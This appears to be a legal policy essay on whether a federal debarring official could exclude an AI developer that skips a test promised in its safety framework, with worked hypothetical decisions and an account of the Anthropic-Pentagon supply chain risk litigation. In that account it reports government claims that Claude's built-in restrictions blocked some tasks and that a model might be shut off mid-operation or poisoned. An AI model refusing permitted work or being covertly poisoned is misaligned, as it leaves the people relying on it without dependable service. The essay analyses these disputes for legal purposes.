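Discipline is difficult because the person responsible is the chief executive. Punishing a project manager who followed the chief executive's instructions would not persuade an official. The board could dismiss the chief executive, or it could cut their pay and give someone else the final say over releases. An official might accept the milder option if the company skipped a single test, but probably not if it lied.

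New controls should fix what went wrong. Everyone involved already knew about the test, so more staff training would do little. The company would achieve much more by barring everyone, including the chief executive, from releasing a model until the head of safety testing confirms that every promised test is complete. Sacilotto notes that officials expect a company to design its own remedies.

The factor on management's understanding creates a problem for the developer's lawyers, whose best argument may be that breaking a voluntary framework is not a cause for debarment. If the chief executive repeats that argument in a meeting with the official, it may sound as though the company sees nothing wrong with skipping the test. The developer can avoid this by arguing in writing that no cause applies while admitting that it broke an important promise.

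The FAR counts potential harm as well as actual harm, so it isn't enough for the developer to show that nobody was hurt. A late test showing that the model was harmless would help the developer's case, although the chief executive didn't know that when approving the release. If the test showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the official would want to know whether the developer had withdrawn the model and warned the health agency.

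### What an administrative agreement might require

An official who still has concerns can settle the case with an administrative agreement. The company promises reforms, and the official lifts the exclusion or does not impose one. These agreements typically last three years, and agencies have to publish them, even if the company approached the official first.

Agencies made only 47 administrative agreements in fiscal year 2023, compared with 1,009 debarments. Those numbers probably understate a large developer's chances of getting an agreement. Many of the people debarred already had convictions, and only 318 companies and individuals were reported to have contested an exclusion or proposed exclusion that year. Robbins and Nguyen also found that agencies exclude small US firms far more often than large ones. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could afford good lawyers and a serious compliance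 program.

Sacilotto describes the usual terms of an agreement. The second column of this table is an inference about how an official might adapt them for an AI developer.

| Common term | Possible version for the developer |
|---|---|
| Independent monitor, at the company's expense | An outside expert confirms before each release that the developer has run every test its framework promises |
| Chief compliance officer | The officer can stop a release and reports to the board |
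| Access to records and employees | The agency can read test results and interview the people who ran the tests |
| Better policies | The developer tells the agency before it weakens its framework |
| Continued cooperation | The developer reports any missed test within five days |
| Consequences for a violation | The official can move to exclude the developer if it breaks the agreement |

The rule on weakening the framework would be essential, because without it the developer could delete the biological test and the monitor would have nothing to check. Requiring advance notice of changes would work better than freezing the framework for three years, because models and tests change quickly.

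The monitor would also need unusual expertise. An accountant could confirm that a test report exists, but could not judge whether the test was a serious attempt to find out if the model could help make a weapon. Larger contractors with established compliance programs can sometimes report to the agency directly instead of paying for a monitor. An official might hesitate to allow that here, since the chief executive had ignored the developer's own program.

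Developers may dislike some of these terms. The company's attorney-client privilege generally does not cover a monitor's work, so a state attorney general might be able to obtain it. Many agreements also require the company to acknowledge that a cause for debarment exists. A developer that believes its broken promise was not a cause would have good reason to resist that acknowledgment, but it might sign anyway to avoid months of exclusion.

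After signing the agreement, the developer would owe the government what it had previously promised only to the public. If it skipped another test, the official could rely on the breach of the agreement without having to argue about whether a voluntary framework matters.

### Decision one: a skipped test and silence

No official is publicly known to have decided a case about a broken AI safety framework. For this decision and the next two, the procedures and burdens of proof come from the FAR, but the likely results and the descriptions of how an official would weigh the evidence are inferences.

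Suppose the developer does not tell the government that it skipped the test. Two months after the launch, the head of safety testing sends the emails to the health agency's inspector general, who refers the case.

The only cause available is the catch-all. The emails prove the breach by a preponderance of the evidence, so there would probably be no hearing. The hard part is explaining why a broken public promise is serious enough to affect present responsibility.

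The developer's strongest mitigating facts are that it told no agency anything false and that no agency is known to have relied on the promise. The main facts against it are the chief executive's role and the release report that left out the test. The developer can improve its position by running the test and taking release decisions away from the chief executive.

The official would most likely send a pre-notice letter, then close the case once the developer replied with the late test results and a new release rule. If the developer gave evasive answers, the official might ask for an administrative agreement. Debarment would become much more plausible if the late test found a serious danger and the developer kept selling the model without telling its customers, because agencies would then face a risk the company had hidden from them.

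The developer could still lose the Army contract. Robbins and Nguyen point out that under the revised FAR text, a contracting officer has to find a bidder nonresponsible unless there is a clear indication that it is responsible. An Army contracting officer who heard about the emails might reject the developer's offer even if the debarring official took no action.

### Decision two: a false assurance to an agency

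Suppose that before the health agency starts using the new model, it asks whether the developer ran all the tests in its framework. The sales team drafts the answer "Yes, all of them," and the chief executive approves it.

No court has ruled, so the official can't use the false statements cause in paragraph (a). The catch-all fits much better here than in the first decision, because HHS has used it against researchers who falsified results. If the false answer also led to a false claim for payment, and the chief executive knowingly failed to disclose it, the official could add the disclosure cause. The false answer could also support a suspension.

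To debar the developer, the official would have to prove that the answer was false and that the company was responsible for the lie. The emails and the chief executive's approval would normally be enough. But if the chief executive claimed to have approved the answer without reading it, that could create a genuine factual dispute and lead to a hearing, which is uncommon. In a suspension case, the official can refuse a hearing if prosecutors advise that it would prejudice their case.

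The best mitigating facts would be a prompt correction and a change of leadership. If the board told the health agency about the lie the same week it found out, dismissed the chief executive and handed over the emails, the official would have good reason to trust the company again, especially if the sales team had known nothing.

In that case, the official would most likely sign an administrative agreement that requires an outside monitor, possibly after a short exclusion. The official might also debar the former chief executive personally, since the rules cover individuals who represent a contractor. If the chief executive stayed and the developer kept insisting that its answer was accurate, the official would most likely debar the developer for up to three years, because an agency can't safely buy a model from a company that lies when asked about its tests.

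### Decision three: a penalty judgment under SB 53

In the last version, the developer has made no false statements to any agency, but California has won its $700,000 judgment over the skipped test, a year and a half after suing. The Army's debarring official coordinates with the health agency.

The official can try to use the "any other offense" cause in paragraph (a)(5). A copy of the judgment proves the violation, and the developer has no right to a hearing on whether it skipped the test. The developer can still argue that the violation does not fit paragraph (a)(5).

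Time helps the developer because it can build a record of keeping its promises. Completing every promised test for several later releases would be better evidence of reform than a promise made the week after the emails leaked. But the official would have reason to doubt that anything had changed if the same chief executive still approved every release and had told investors that the lawsuit was a nuisance.

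The official would most likely send a pre-notice letter and then take no further action, provided the developer has had a clean record since the launch and someone other than the chief executive now controls releases. If the chief executive still controls them, an administrative agreement is more likely. The judgment makes the cause easier to prove than in the first decision, but the official has to decide whether agencies need protection now, and the skipped test is almost two years old. A second skipped test would quickly change the likely outcome, because the official could treat the two breaches as a pattern.

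If the official debarred the developer and an appeals court later reversed the judgment, the developer could ask the official to shorten or end the debarment.

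## Fair notice, retaliation and the effect on future promises

If an official debarred a developer for breaking a purely voluntary promise, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. It would probably argue that no rule gave it fair notice and that the official's reasoning was poor. If its executives had criticized the government, it could also claim retaliation. Another objection is that debarment would push developers to promise less, but this is a policy argument and would not help the developer much in court.

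### Did the developer have fair notice?

The leading case on fair notice in debarment is *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (Burger, 1964). In 1960 the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that sold surplus farm goods, suspended an exporter by telegram. It suspected the exporter of misusing official inspection certificates for goods shipped to Brazil. More than two years later it set the exclusion at five years, in a letter that gave no reasons. It had published no rules on debarring companies for this kind of misconduct, and it never held a hearing.

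The D.C. Circuit held the debarment invalid. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that nobody has a right to government contracts but that an agency may not exclude a company arbitrarily. He wrote that debarment "cannot be left to administrative improvisation on a case-by-case basis" and that fairness required published standards, specific charges, a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and findings based on the record.

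The FAR now supplies most of what was missing in 1960, including a list of causes and a procedure for contesting them. But a company can't tell from the catch-all whether it covers skipping a voluntary test, so the developer in the running example could argue that an official who used it against them was still improvising.

If the developer claims that it didn't know what it was supposed to do, a good reply is that it wrote the standard itself. It did not need a regulation to know that the release would break its promise.

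That answer is weaker if the developer claims it didn't know the government could exclude it for breaking the promise. Considering a similar point, Burger accepted that an experienced businessman could have expected the agency to do something about misused certificates, but thought the businessman could only have guessed what it would do and by what process. The head of the exporting company had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over essentially the same acts. If he was entitled to clearer warning, a company that broke a lawful, unenforceable promise seems to have at least as good a claim to it.

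The government could point out that the FAR leaves open only which conduct counts, and that a catch-all can never list everything. It could add that fair notice matters most when an agency imposes a penalty, which debarment is not meant to be. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but threw out a $25,000 fine because the company had no fair warning of that reading. Burger also saw debarment as protection rather than punishment, but he still required published standards. He noted that, besides the lost sales, exclusion can alarm a company's bank and creditors and hurt its share price.

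The fair notice objection is strong against debarment for the skipped test alone. It is strongest for a developer too small to be covered by SB 53's framework requirement, because a larger one should have known that the law required it to keep the promise. The objection is weak if the developer lied to the health agency about the test, because any contractor should expect that it could lose a customer's trust by lying to them.

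An agency could largely remove the fair notice problem by announcing that it may treat a knowing breach of a published safety framework as a cause for debarment, then applying that policy to later breaches. A case against a developer that skipped a test before the announcement would still be hard to decide.

### How a court would review the decision

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a debarment that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

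The judge normally looks at the agency's record and asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision, so the judge in *Frech* could uphold a debarment he might not have imposed himself. If the official in the running example considered the emails and the developer's reforms and explained why the company was still a risk, a court would be reluctant to reweigh the evidence. It would defer less on whether the catch-all covers voluntary promises at all, because that is a question of law.

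Deference doesn't protect an official who adds new grounds for debarment without notifying the contractor. The law firm Venable (2017) describes a decision in which a federal court found that GSA had wrongly debarred a contractor named Friedler on two factual grounds that were not in its notice. The conduct behind both grounds happened after GSA sent the notice. The court added that GSA would have needed to give notice even if it had used the new facts only to lengthen the debarment.

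Courts also expect officials to justify their conclusions about a company's character. In *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (D.D.C. 1976), the judge quoted Burger on the power of debarment and said that an official must take great care to decide correctly. The official in that case had "simply inferred" the conclusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts can also overturn a debarment if the official meant to punish the contractor.

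The table shows how an official could make mistakes like these in the developer's case.

| Mistake | Authority | Possible version in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving no reasons | Burger | The decision says only that the breach was "serious" |
| Relying on facts that were not in the notice | *Friedler*, as described by Venable | The notice mentions the skipped test, but the decision relies on the chief executive's false answer to a reporter |
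| Relying on a bare inference | D.D.C. | The official assumes that a company that skipped one test will cheat its customers |
| Punishing instead of protecting | Congressional Research Service | The official writes that other developers need a warning |

The developer might also have a case even if no agency formally debarred it. Agencies generally may not shut a company out without formally debarring it, a practice lawyers call "de facto debarment". One Army contracting officer could reject the developer's offer because of the emails, and that would be an ordinary decision about one contract. But if the Army rejected every offer for a year on the same ground without proposing debarment, the developer could argue that the Army had skipped the required process.

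The developer could win in court and still be ineligible for contracts. Courts sometimes leave an exclusion in place while the agency corrects a procedural mistake, and the agency can then reach the same result with better reasons.

### Retaliation against critics

The First Amendment limits the government's freedom to drop contractors for what they say. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler for a Kansas county said that its board had ended his contract because he criticized it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors in his position, and that courts must weigh their right to speak against the government's interests as a customer, much as they do for public employees.

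The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit by Anthropic, explains how a company proves retaliation. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing even without the speech, not just that it could have.

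Suppose the chief executive in the running example publishes an article attacking the administration's AI policy, and a week later an official proposes to debar the developer over the skipped test. Even though the breach is real, the government would have to show that it would also have acted against a developer that skipped a test but hadn't criticized the policy. It would struggle to show this because it has no earlier case to point to. The first developer to face debarment on this ground would therefore have an unusually good retaliation claim if it had also been a prominent critic.

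An agency could protect itself against claims of retaliation by treating similar breaches alike. If it had sent pre-notice letters to three developers that skipped tests, including one that supported the administration, such a claim would be much less convincing.

The catch-all is easier to misuse than most causes because it doesn't require a court judgment or a violation of a contract term or statute. The threats against the National Academies and Harvard suggest that this risk is real. An official who disliked a developer's politics could search its framework for a missed commitment, and would be more likely to find one in a longer, more detailed framework.

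### Anthropic's exclusion for keeping its limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is nearly the reverse of the running example, in which a developer breaks its commitments. The government excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop commitments.

According to Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon agreed in a July 2025 contract to follow Anthropic's usage policy, which barred the use of Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Like a developer's promise to run a test, these limits began as a company's own policy, although they bound the customer rather than the developer.

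That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

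The designation was not a debarment under the FAR. The Pentagon relied on two statutes meant to stop people from sabotaging or manipulating government technology. Neither statute requires a listed cause for debarment or a finding about present responsibility, and one lets an agency head delay notice for urgent national security reasons. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations argued in a court brief that the Pentagon had effectively debarred Anthropic without the process that debarment requires.

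Anthropic sued twice because different courts review actions under the two statutes. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Action under review | The president's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
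| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Anthropic can't alter a model after that | Yes. Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing some government tasks, and a dispute over a military operation left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform |
| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No. It should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Yes. It got prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest the decision |
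| Why did the government act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She objected to the much broader measures, which covered agencies with no role in national security and, on their face, contractors' private dealings with Anthropic unrelated to military work. The government had no evidence that national security required such broad measures.

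She also found the designation arbitrary and apparently pretextual. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that the Pentagon prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued instead that a future model might be poisoned. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, a senior official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A debarring official could make the same mistakes if the president publicly demanded a company's exclusion and the agency had to find a cause afterward.

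The two courts disagreed over motive, and there is evidence for both views. Anthropic had spoken about AI safety for years, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the new terms. But the same usage limits had been in place for two years, and the memo blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The disagreement matters to other developers because, if the D.C. Circuit is right, the government can exclude a company for insisting on a published limit, as long as the government objects to the limit and not to the company's advocacy. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticized the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

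The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon exclusion 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon exclusion remains in force for now, but civilian agencies can buy Claude through GSA.

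### Would developers promise less?

Debarment for broken promises could hurt the developers that make the firmest ones, and their lawyers would have a good reason to soften the next version of the framework. If the developer in the running example had written "we aim to test new models for biological risk where practicable", it could have released the model on time without a clear breach. A rival that promised no biological test would face no threat of debarment for skipping one. Developers already loosen their frameworks without this threat, as OpenAI did in 2025.

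Anthropic's exclusion adds to this incentive. A developer could lose military contracts for keeping a promise about how customers may use its models, then lose civilian contracts for breaking a promise about testing. The government could defend each decision separately, but a cautious company might conclude that it should promise as little as possible.

There is no direct evidence of how developers would respond to debarment over a framework. The closest evidence comes from the California case, where 38 people who work on AI told the court that the measures against Anthropic discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. This suggests companies notice when the government excludes a competitor, though the evidence concerns what people say about AI rather than what they promise to do.

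Other industries offer mixed evidence on whether legal risk leads companies to say less. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a false advertising suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike responded by withholding its corporate responsibility report. It settled the suit in 2003 and was publishing reports again by 2005.

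Website privacy policies survived enforcement much better. Many companies first posted them voluntarily, and in 1998 the FTC brought a case against the web host GeoCities for misleading users about what it did with their information. Companies kept their policies, partly because California began requiring commercial websites to post them in 2004. But the law left most of the content to the companies, and many wrote policies so broad that they would be hard to break. AI developers could easily do the same with their safety frameworks.

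Courts have sometimes refused to enforce corporate promises for a related reason. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, investors sued, claiming the code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in 2017, treating the code as a statement of aspirations. It worried that otherwise almost any ethical lapse could become securities fraud. A promise to run a particular test before release is much more specific than an ethics code, so the case helps the developer only a little.

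The best reply to the incentive objection is that the largest developers can no longer simply withdraw their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that deleted its biological test would have to publicly explain why, which may deter the most embarrassing cuts. But the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say, so it would do less to prevent vague commitments. Smaller developers could drop their frameworks altogether.

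Agencies could also reward firm promises. If the Army gave a higher score to bidders that committed to a biological test, the developer would have a commercial reason to keep the word "will" in its framework. The Army could then put the promise in the contract, and an official would no longer need the catch-all ground for debarment to deal with a breach.

An official could reduce the harm to incentives by debarring developers only for deception about a breach, not for the breach itself. A developer that skipped a test and promptly told its customers would then have little reason to regret making the promise. But a developer could also break its promises repeatedly as long as it admitted doing so. A single missed test seems tolerable if disclosed, since agencies that know about it can stop using the model. Skipping the biological test for every new model would be less tolerable, even if the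 developer announced it each time, but by then customers would have little reason to rely on the promise.
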